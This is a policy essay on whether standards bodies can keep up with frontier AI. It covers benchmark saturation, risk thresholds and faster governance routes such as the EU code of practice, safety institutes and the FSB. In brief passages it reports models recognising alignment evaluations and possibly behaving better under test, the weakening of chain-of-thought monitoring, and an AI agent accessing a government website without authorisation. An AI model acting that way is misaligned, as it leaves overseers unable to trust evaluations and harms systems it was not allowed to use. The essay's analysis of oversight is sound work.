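Whether a standards body is fast enough depends on how long it takes to agree on a text relative to how long the content stays current. A railway gauge that takes four years to agree on can serve for a century, but an AI test that takes four years may no longer be informative when it is published.

The first duration is simple to calculate. A 36-month project that begins in December 2026 would publish its standard in December 2029, and an 18-month project would publish in June 2028. The actual dates would be slightly later, because these leave out the preliminary work and the final vote. The second duration has to be estimated from evidence about how long AI tests have stayed useful.

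### How long a test stays useful

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix problems taken from real software projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and developers soon reported scores on it in most major releases. In February 2026, 18 months after the test was published, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised everyone to stop relying on it because it had design faults and its answers had leaked into training data. According to The Decoder, leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had memorised some of the original fixes.

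OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. It later reported that the leading models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At that rate they would reach 100% in under three more months, though scores usually rise more slowly as they get close to the maximum.

The research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025. The best model at the time scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

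These tests measure coding and mathematics, and no regulator will halt a release because a model is good at mathematics. Tests for dangerous skills, such as help with a biological weapon, may become outdated at a different rate. But the evidence is still relevant because OpenAI tracks coding ability under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

A saturated test can still show that models have crossed a threshold, as when the threshold is a score of 50 and every new model scores 95. But it can no longer distinguish a model just above it from one far above it, and developers can't use the test to show that a new model is still below the threshold.

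### How much changes during one project

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of the software tasks they can complete, counted in the time a human programmer would need. Understanding AI gives about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, about the length of one 36-month ISO project. A committee that began choosing test problems to suit GPT-4 when it came out would have been about to publish them when Claude Opus 4.6 was released.

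The pace has probably increased since. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying internal data, and it estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the past year brought as much progress on benchmarks as the two years before it. If that pace holds, a 36-month project that starts now will span as much progress as six years used to bring.

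The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. METR's measurements also face the same problem as everyone else's. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's benchmarks increasingly saturated.

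METR thinks AI itself is responsible for most of the current speed-up, so the rate might also keep rising. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If the extrapolation is right, standards due in 2028 and 2029 would both come too late to matter. It may well be wrong, but a committee that plans on a steady pace is also relying on a forecast.

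### Tests that models recognise

A test can also lose value without scores rising, if models learn to recognise it. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

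Standards bodies could make this worse because they publish their texts. A test printed in an ISO standard could soon end up in training data, as the SWE-bench problems did. The WTO's principles for international standards include transparency, but a good test has to stay secret. OpenAI is building non-public tests for this reason, according to The Decoder, although outsiders can't check them. The Decoder also sees a possible commercial motive for retiring SWE-bench Verified, since a leaked test can inflate the scores of a company's rivals.

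A committee could avoid the problem by leaving the test questions out of the standard and instead setting rules for an independent laboratory that writes them, keeps them secret and replaces them on a schedule.

### The last months before publication

A committee can replace the test in a draft standard with a newer one until quite late, so much of the time it spends on the standard need not make the test out of date. The relevant delay is the time between the final choice of test and publication.

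Let L be the number of months for which a test stays informative after the committee chooses it, and F the number of months from that choice to publication. The published test is then useful for L − F months. If a new edition appears every R months, the standard contains a working test for this share of the time:

(L − F) / R

At ISO, the two votes and publication take up to 24 weeks, so F is about five and a half months, even if the committee needs no time to answer comments. A test that lasts 14 months, as FrontierMath Tier 4 did, would be useful for eight and a half months after publication. With a new edition every 36 months, the standard would contain a working test 24% of the time.

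EN 18286, the European quality management standard, took a year to get from the working group's agreement to legal effect. On that timetable, the same test would be useful for two months, or 6% of the time. If the committee chose the test at the start of a 36-month project, the test would be nearly two years out of date when the standard was published.

A lower voting threshold would not change any of this, because the voting and publication periods are the same length whatever majority the rules require. A Publicly Available Specification would help more, because it needs one eight-week vote, so F might be three months. If a consortium supplied a new test every year and the committee approved each one, a working test would be in print about 11 months in 12, but the committee would do little more than endorse the consortium's work.

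### What lasts and what doesn't

A frontier AI standard could contain several kinds of material, which go out of date at very different rates. The table gives rough estimates of how long each kind stays current. The estimates for test sets are based on the cases above, and the rest on how long earlier standards have lasted.

| Content | What makes it go out of date | Likely life | Could a consensus body settle it in time? |
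|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | New kinds of system | Three years or more, with additions | Yes |
| Reporting duties and management processes | Changes in how companies work | Five years or more | Yes |
| Evaluation procedures | Changes in how models work or behave under test | Two to four years | Only if it keeps them general |
| Particular test sets | Rising scores and leaks | Eight to 18 months | No, except through yearly specifications |
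| Thresholds set as a test score or an amount of computing | Whatever makes the measure go out of date | One to three years | No |
| Thresholds set as an amount of harm | Changes in the risk people accept | Decades | The text would last, but agreement is unlikely |

Vocabulary is the safest thing to standardize. SC 42's 2022 definitions needed an amendment for generative AI and soon another for agents, but both add terms and leave most of the old ones unchanged. Management processes last even longer. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, complained that ISO and IEC took four to five years to produce their AI risk management standard. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports the remark under the heading of a "pacing problem". The delay did leave companies without guidance for years, but the standard does not depend on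 any particular model, so it was still usable when it came out.

Incident reporting is the clearest gap that a slow committee could fill, because a rule on who must report what, to whom and how soon would apply equally to this year's models and those of 2030. Ziosi and colleagues found that the general risk standards they examined do not explicitly cover reporting serious incidents, although some developers' own frameworks do. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), NIST, the US standards agency, listed incident response plans and shared testing practices as ready for standardisation in 2024, but thought that methods for explaining a model's behaviour needed more basic research first.

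Some evaluation procedures would stay useful over time because they don't depend on which questions the tester asks. Google tests its models with the extra tools users are likely to attach. Microsoft compares the risk before and after it adds safeguards. Anthropic and Microsoft both start with a light check and run a fuller one if they find warning signs.

Other procedures depend on how current models happen to work. In December 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first in a line of "reasoning" models that write out their thinking before they answer. Reading that text, usually with a second AI model as the monitor, became a common way to catch misbehaviour. Two years later, the AI Security Institute reported that several of the properties that make this possible were weakening. A committee that had started writing a monitoring standard in December 2024, with 36 months to finish, would still have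 a year left and would need to rethink its main method.

SC 42 seems to distinguish guidance on benchmarks from the benchmarks themselves. One part of its testing series, ISO/IEC 42119-8, will give guidance on what makes a good benchmark. Two other parts mention benchmarks from the consortium MLCommons as examples of standardised testing. Because these are only examples, they can go out of date without making the rest of the document obsolete.

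Numerical thresholds can limit either the rate of harm or a substitute measure, such as a test score. Aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. That limit dates back to at least 1988 and has remained in use through many changes in aircraft design because it refers to crashes rather than a particular technology. Regulators can apply it because engineers know how often parts fail. No one has comparable data on how often an AI model would help someone start an epidemic, so developers use substitute measures, and their thresholds become outdated as quickly as the tests do.

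### What governments and companies have agreed

At an AI summit hosted by South Korea and Britain in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, including most of the leading American developers and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, to explain how it chose them, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

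The companies could agree so quickly because none of them had to accept a threshold set by anyone else. Their agreement was effectively a process standard, so a company can meet it with either a lax threshold or a strict one.

The day after the companies signed, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement* to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risk would be severe without safeguards. China did not join them. The ministers wanted proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris declaration contained no thresholds, and in July 2026 the two leaders of the UN's AI Dialogue were still calling for agreed ones.

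Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though it can argue that its model is an exception. Exceeding the threshold adds duties but does not stop a release, which must have made the threshold easier for legislators to accept.

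Computing is easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it tracks danger less well each year. METR is confident that faster growth in computing does not explain the recent acceleration, so something else is making models better. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, then after three years a developer could match a model at today's EU threshold with a 27th of the computing, about 3.7 × 10^23 operations, and face none of the duties. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold will also cover models that are far behind the frontier. The Act lets the European Commission adjust the threshold without a new law, which should be much quicker than reopening an international standard.

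### Where developers' thresholds differ

Ziosi and colleagues compared the thresholds in developers' safety frameworks as they stood in October 2025. Most describe a catastrophic scenario in words and give no number. Amazon sets one threshold for each type of risk, while OpenAI has two levels, "high" and "critical". Meta bases its thresholds on harmful outcomes, while most others base theirs on what a model can do. Anthropic modelled its levels loosely on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It explains its thresholds more fully than most, although every signatory to the Seoul commitments was meant to explain its thresholds.

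The consequences of crossing a threshold differ too. Meta uses its thresholds to decide whether to stop development, withhold the model or release it, while Anthropic ties each threshold to a set of safeguards. The frameworks rarely connect levels to the likelihood and severity of harm, so even within one company it is hard to know whether the same level means the same danger for weapons as for automated research.

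OpenAI counts only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. If the baseline includes what people can already get elsewhere, a rival's careless release lowers the marginal risk of every model that follows. A standard written this way would then loosen without anyone revising it.

A common number would not end the arguments either, as a recent dispute over Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress shows. Under the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July. Early in November, Anthropic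 told investors that it might imminently meet the "dramatically accelerated" threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

The threshold is a factor of two, and METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so they cannot show whether it has been crossed. A standards committee that adopted this threshold would face the same dispute, with several companies and their governments taking part. It would first have to agree on how to measure the rate of progress, which is still an open research problem.

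### Should standards bodies wait?

Roberts and Ziosi think standards bodies should stay away from questions like this one. They studied fairness in language models, and their interviewees thought the formal bodies' processes were ill-equipped for cutting-edge issues. The 50 interviewees included people who write standards, people in rival consortia, and people in government and business who use the standards. Roberts and Ziosi wanted the last two groups because people who write standards have an interest in finding more things to standardise.

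The slow procedure was only part of the problem. Researchers know a good deal about bias in systems that sort job applicants, because they can count who gets an interview. A model that writes text has no such obvious result to count, and experts have not agreed on what a fair model would look like. A body that needs consensus can't set a standard until they do. Experts have not settled many tests for dangerous behaviour either, so standards for those have to wait too.

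Roberts and Ziosi do not think that using ISO and IEC's faster procedures more often would solve this, so they would leave "leading-edge" testing methods to partners. A single standard on size and strength is enough for a shipping container, but for an AI model, someone also has to write more detailed specifications beneath the standard and revise them often.

MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, both non-profits, have formal links to SC 42, but the safety institutes, which have been writing some of the most relevant methods, seemed to have only weak ones. The UK's AI Security Institute alone has studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. At that rate it would study about 45 more during one 36-month project, and a committee with no link to the institute would have to learn from its publications.

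The main argument against waiting is that late standards can be dangerous when they concern safety. A committee that waits until everyone understands how a model could help to kill thousands of people may get that understanding from the event itself, whereas waiting to standardize a plug causes only some inconvenience. Missing standards also helped to push back the AI Act's high-risk duties by a year or more. Meanwhile, developers are already building their own tests and thresholds, and they will be less willing to change them in 2029 than they are now.

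These are good reasons to start early on processes and reporting, but weaker ones for tests and thresholds, because an out-of-date standard with legal force can be worse than none. If a harmonised European standard contained a test that every model had learned to pass, the presumption of compliance would protect only the developer. An early standard on tests would need an expiry date. A Publicly Available Specification has one, but its six-year limit is far too long for this purpose.

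### The part of a threshold that experts can't settle

A risk threshold combines an estimate of what a model can do, an estimate of how much harm would follow, and a decision about how much harm to accept. Better science improves the two estimates. Speed is not the only obstacle to a common threshold, because people must still agree on how much harm to accept.

Suppose everyone agrees that releasing a certain model adds a one-in-a-million chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. On average that is one death a year, fewer than many ordinary products cause. One government might accept the risk for that reason, while another might refuse because it cares more about the worst case than the average, or because the profits would go to a company in another country while its own citizens shared the danger. Further testing would not settle their disagreement, because they already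 agree on the size of the risk.

Codex had this problem with zilpaterol, when members split 88 to 49 over the limits even though nearly everyone accepted the scientists' assessment. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described something similar in AI. One said that standards work grew out of purely technical questions and tends to focus on whether someone followed a proper procedure. An ISO/IEC technical report on bias in AI shows this tendency, since it treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness.

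The best example is the American "four-fifths rule", under which an employer may be discriminating if it selects people from a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. According to one interviewee, a system that followed a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain. A worldwide committee could not have agreed on 80%, however long it took.

Fairness may be an unusually hard case, because countries' discrimination laws conflict. No government wants amateurs to be able to make biological weapons, so countries should find it easier to agree on which dangers to test for than on what counts as fair. It is harder to agree on how much certainty to demand before a release and who should bear the burden of a delay. Governments whose companies lead the field have different interests here from those whose companies don't, and technical committees have neither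 the authority nor the means to trade those interests off against each other.

Aviation handled this by dividing the work. The Federal Aviation Administration, a US government agency that answers to elected politicians, included the one-in-a-billion figure in its 1988 guidance. Engineers could then argue about how to show that an aircraft met it. For frontier AI, governments would have to choose the threshold, and a standards body could write the method for showing that a model was below it, provided the method was general enough to last.

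*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* suggests that thresholds would suit a small group of governments with a similar appetite for risk. It proposes the 11 original signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a separate statement from the 2024 summit. These were ten countries, including the United States, and the EU. The paper rates the group high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. It leaves work such as shared methods for explaining what happens inside a model to SC 42, whose membership is worldwide. China was never in the small group, and since 2024 the United States has turned against global governance of AI.

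## Routes that do not wait for worldwide consensus

The ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration in 2024 no longer agree on much about AI governance. Other groups have gone ahead without worldwide agreement, and some have produced a text in under a year. They did this by reducing the number of people who had to agree, and most gave up some legal force or membership in exchange.

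### The EU's code: many commenters, thirteen authors

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were due to start long before any European standard could cover them, so the Act provided for a code of practice in the meantime. Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, campaign groups and national officials. The participants had no vote, and 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs appointed by the European Commission's AI Office, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the text. They published drafts in November, December and March, took comments on each, and published the final code on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the member states accepted it as adequate three weeks later.

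Work on the code took 283 days, less than a quarter of the 1,241 days that EN 18286 took from request to citation, but it still finished ten weeks after its legal deadline. The comparison slightly favours the code, because an auditor must be able to check a company against EN 18286 clause by clause, whereas the code's safety and security chapter leaves the main judgement to the company. That chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models. Each developer defines its own levels of risk and explains which ones it would accept, so the code is mostly a process standard.

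The chairs could reject an objection without persuading the objector, which is probably the main reason they were quick. They still had to write something that companies would sign. The first draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, and the third draft made this optional, over the protests of some members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. The final code requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Corporate Europe Observatory, the group behind the Ombudsman's inquiry, complained that developers had the best access to the chairs because they had their own workshops. The need for voluntary signatures can evidently weaken a text even without a consensus rule.

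Most of the large American developers signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta's refusal did not block the code or exempt the company from the law. The code has force because the Act's duties apply to every developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, and a developer that hasn't signed must show the Commission some other way of meeting them.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For that first year, it promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described the start of enforcement as making Brussels the world's top AI regulator. The Commission can now demand documents, test models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15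 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Safety institutes that test together

In late 2023 Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test frontier models, and other countries followed. In November 2024 ten members met in San Francisco to form the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member, but it later created its own counterpart.

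The network has no power to make rules. At its first meeting, the members agreed in a joint statement that assessments of a model's risks should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many kinds of participant, repeated over time, and reproducible. These qualities are uncontroversial, but a tester would need more detail to carry out an assessment.

The joint tests are more useful. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's Llama models and compared results. The second covered ten languages. The third, in July 2025, looked at AI agents, and was meant more to find out how to test them than to measure how well they did. The institutes examined how agents might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Such exercises show where two competent laboratories get different results from what they thought was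 the same test, which a standards committee needs to know before it writes the procedure.

The institutes ran three joint tests in about eight months. They could move this fast partly because a joint test needs only the institutes that want to run it, while a joint statement needs every signatory to agree. An institute that dislikes a test's design can sit out without stopping the others. The drawback is that developers don't have to act on the findings.

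In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name, and the United States had renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The network's new name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in, since it describes technical work. The change may be a sensible compromise to keep the country with most of the leading developers, but it also lowers the chance that the network will ever recommend when a developer should stop.

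### What companies write for themselves

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It aimed to advance safety research, identify best practices and share knowledge with governments and academics, according to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*. Members must develop and deploy frontier models, as the Forum defines them, and show a strong commitment to making them safe. These requirements exclude the customers, auditors and civil society groups that a formal standards body would have to admit.

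In 2025 the Forum published a series of technical reports on developers' safety frameworks, which cover assessing a model's capabilities, setting thresholds, choosing safeguards and using outside assessors. They are the nearest thing to a shared account of how the leading companies do this work. The series came out about two years after the Forum began, even though its members are few, well funded and mostly in the same country. The reports are not binding, so a company that disagrees with one can keep its own method.

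The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is meant to go further. In April 2026, a contributor to Lawfare proposed that the US government regulate frontier AI through a supervised self-regulator like FINRA. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each published a plan for federal AI governance in June, and Google's plan used the FINRA structure. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for such a body and said he wanted it running by the end of the year. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a board of independent technical experts would review models, industry would pay for the staff and computing, and the body would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for cyber and biological risks. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all praised the plan.

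The features that make FINRA's rules binding all come from government. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026), a proponent of the model lists them: firms must join, a federal agency can direct or overrule the body, and its rules have the force of law, subject to appeal in the federal courts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA.

The version that the three companies are now planning has none of these. According to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, the White House's draft executive order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, also reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. The White House then told Google, Anthropic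 and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved. Neither Zuckerberg nor Huang had a formal vote. A government that wants the whole industry's support before it acts gives the largest companies something close to a veto, with no procedure for overriding it.

Besides working on testing, incident reports and auditors, the authority would specify how companies should carry out promises they have already made. Most of these rules are durable enough that a slow committee could also write them, but the authority could start on them next year. The working group has not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. CAISI already runs some, and some members doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models.

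Membership is also unsettled. The authority would write the criteria for which models need assessment. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round, though a sufficiently capable model could bring them in later. Some people in the industry fear that the first members would create a barrier to entry by writing rules that later ones have to meet. The candidates reportedly include Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, for the authority's leadership and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, for scientific adviser. The working group had not yet approached some of the candidates.

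### Promises to the White House

Five days after The Information's report, six companies signed an agreement with President Trump. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, each signatory should set up four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
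- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- a committee of independent board members that hears from all of these and makes sure the company fixes what they find

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which later reports list as SpaceX. Zuckerberg and Huang signed although they had opposed a regulator. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, nor did any company outside the United States.

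The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies accepted some in December after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and publish a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by the end of January.

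The accord's minimum standards are due 124 days after the signing, whereas at ISO the vote on whether to start a project can take 84 days. But the accord will produce internal standards, so there could be up to six different ones, each written by the company that has to meet it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices, but nobody has announced a date or a decision rule for that. There is a deadline for hiring the auditors but not for their work.

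Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duty, although its text leaves open the possibility that the measures will one day become law. Breaking a promise would embarrass a company and perhaps damage its relations with an administration that can award it contracts, so the accord has some force for as long as the administration cares about it.

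### Statements, and a board that does not exist yet

A week before the accord, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission published a joint call for control of frontier models. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) gives the number as 20 countries. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Singapore. They want developers to accept mandatory testing before release, with outside experts who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, check compliance and convene governments when a model's capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) lists these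 requests.

The last request leaves out the hard part, which is first agreeing on the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the statement, so almost every leading developer is based in a country that stayed out. Like the summit declarations, the statement needed only its signatories' consent, and it commits them to nothing specific.

The agreement may still matter within the countries that signed it. On 10 November, White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that Australia, one of the signatories, planned a new AI regulator and legal duties for frontier developers, including risk assessments, outside evaluation of models and incident reports. The direct cause was an incident in June in which an OpenAI agent accessed a government health insurance statistics website without authorisation. Australia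 did not need any other country's agreement, and one incident seems to have moved it faster than years of summits. If several countries pass similar laws, they will want a shared test method so that developers don't face a dozen different ones. That demand could help a standards body more than a new voting rule would.

Canada wants a permanent body, which its prime minister, Mark Carney, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, have been promoting as a Technology Stability Board. The name comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. On 22 September Solomon said he had discussed an AI safety organisation with counterparts abroad (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December, when the board was still a proposal, he said something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister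 says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). The board's speed would depend on choices Canada has not made public, above all whether it would include both the United States and China.

### The Financial Stability Board as a model

The G20, a group of large economies, created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including the United States and China, along with international bodies such as the IMF. Under its charter, a plenary of all the members makes decisions by consensus, so in principle any member can hold up a text. Those decisions are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations, as the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) repeats on its opening page.

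Despite this, the FSB has agreed on a hard numerical minimum. After 2008, governments wanted the largest banks to be able to fail without a public rescue, which requires enough shareholders' money and long-term debt to absorb their losses. The G20 asked the FSB for proposals in September 2013, and the FSB published a draft in November 2014 and the final rule in November 2015. The banks had to hold shareholders' money and long-term debt equal to 16% of their risk-weighted assets from 2019, and 18% from 2022. Banks based in emerging economies, in practice the Chinese ones, had until 2025 and 2028 to meet these two levels.

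A consensus body that included both Washington and Beijing therefore settled a threshold in 26 months by letting one group comply six years later. Unequal duties of this kind let an agreement be stricter without losing members. This is the most encouraging precedent in this field for a rule about frontier models, but three conditions made it easier than an AI threshold would be. The members had all just paid for a crisis. They were also regulators with legal powers over banks at home, so they could turn the agreed number into national law themselves. And a large bank needs licences in foreign financial centres, whose regulators can refuse them. Few governments have an AI regulator with comparable powers, and a developer can run a dangerous model without a licence.

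The FSB's work on AI is much milder. On 10 June 2026 it published 12 proposed practices for banks and other financial institutions that use AI. Four concern governance of AI across the organisation, six concern risks at different stages of developing and using it, and two concern cybersecurity and outside suppliers. Comments closed six weeks later, on 22 July. Respondents included bankers' associations in several countries, insurers and technology firms (FSB, 2026). The final report was due in October. Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve official who chairs the committee responsible, said members had worked on "an accelerated timeframe" to keep up with the technology.

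Four months from a public draft to a final text would be quick for any international body. But the FSB (2026) stated that the practices are not meant to establish an international standard or prescribe an approach, and that it did not develop them to address the recent risks from frontier models, so members had little to lose by agreeing. The practices may still have some force, because national supervisors will probably use them when they inspect banks. The law firm Skadden expects this in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) and advises its clients to compare their own governance with the practices now.

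The report's politics are more surprising than its content, because the administration that rejects global governance of AI was leading an agreement on AI practices in a body that includes China. Bowman described the report as an American deliverable for the G20. The subject was narrow, the bank regulators involved had known each other for years, and nobody called it AI governance. The same approach might work among regulators of medical devices or aviation, for example, but it might work much less well for deciding whether a company may release its most capable model.

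### Is it the size or the rule?

The routes that have produced something, or have a date for doing so, compare as follows.

| Route | Whose agreement it needs | Time taken or planned | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 13 chairs, then the Commission and member states | Nine months | The AI Act, with fines since August 2026 |
| Institutes' joint tests | The institutes that take part | Three exercises in about eight months | None |
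| White House Accord | Six companies and the White House | Four months from signing to minimum standards | A public promise |
| Standards Authority | Three companies so far | Launch planned within nine months of the first proposal | Undecided |
| FSB practices on AI | Members from 24 jurisdictions | Four months from draft to final text | National supervisors |

Simple arithmetic gives some support to the idea that small groups are faster than large ones. If each member is 95% likely to accept a text, a group of ten reaches unanimity 60% of the time and a group of 24 does so 29% of the time, against 10% for the 45 countries in SC 42. A group of ten also has only 45 pairs of members who might disagree, compared with 990 in a group of 45.

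On the same assumptions, however, ISO's rule, which allows up to a quarter of votes against, would pass nearly every text in a group of 45. A looser voting rule would raise the odds of passing a text more than a smaller membership would. A smaller membership would speed up the work before the vote, where AI standards have lost most of their time. Having hundreds of experts, each entitled to an answer, leads to four hundred requests to reconsider a point.

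The EU code was finished in nine months even though nearly 1,000 people took part. Participants could comment, but their agreement was not required, and the 13 people drafting the code could decide when to stop consulting. Speed seems to depend more on how many people must agree to the text than on how many take part. A standards body could copy part of this approach without reducing the number of participants. CEN and CENELEC tried something similar in October 2025 when they gave six drafts to a small group, but that group still had to satisfy the working groups afterwards, and the drafts were unfinished a year later.

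These cases don't show how much group size affects speed, because the fast groups also chose easier subjects or left the hard ones to each member. The accord calls for companies to write their own standards, the EU code lets them decide how much risk to accept, and the FSB's practices are advisory. The only demanding rule among these, the FSB's limit for large banks, took 26 months, only slightly less than an average ISO standard.

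### Writing the text first and seeking consensus later

A small group can write quickly and a consensus body can make the result international, so the obvious plan is to use one and then the other. The EU's AI Act already sets out this sequence, letting developers rely on the code of practice only until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models is published. Work on that standard has not begun. The standards JTC 21 is drafting cover high-risk systems instead.

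NIST, the American standards agency, began piloting another version in March 2025. It collects comments from anyone interested, writes a complete first text, called a "zero draft", and gives it to a standards body as a starting point. The first subjects included documentation for models and datasets, and methods of testing AI systems. By the summer of 2025, NIST had released an outline of the testing draft for comment. The aim is to save committees the months they spend getting to a first draft. The stalled datasets and bias groups at JTC 21 would have been good candidates for this help.

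The committee is free to rewrite a zero draft, unlike a text that goes through the Adoption Process at ISO and IEC or a Publicly Available Specification. That makes the text more acceptable but saves less time. Under the Adoption Process, a text written as quickly as the EU code (283 days) could become an International Standard in about 15 months, including 24 weeks of voting. With a zero draft, the committee might take a year just to argue about the text, though it would at least have a specific text to work from.

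The best evidence that the two-step path can work for AI comes from 2019. A group of about 50 experts first met in September 2018 to draft AI principles for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, which adopted them in May 2019 together with six non-members. In June the G20, which includes China, Russia and India, adopted principles drawn from them. The process took nine months, but principles such as transparency and accountability were stated generally enough for any government to sign.

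In 1988 a committee of banking supervisors from about a dozen rich countries agreed on minimum capital for international banks. More than 100 countries later adopted the rule, though most had no say in it. China joined the committee only in 2009. Countries adopted the rule because foreign lenders and regulators treated compliance as a sign of a sound bank. This wider adoption took years, but it gave most of the world common capital minimums without going through a consensus body.

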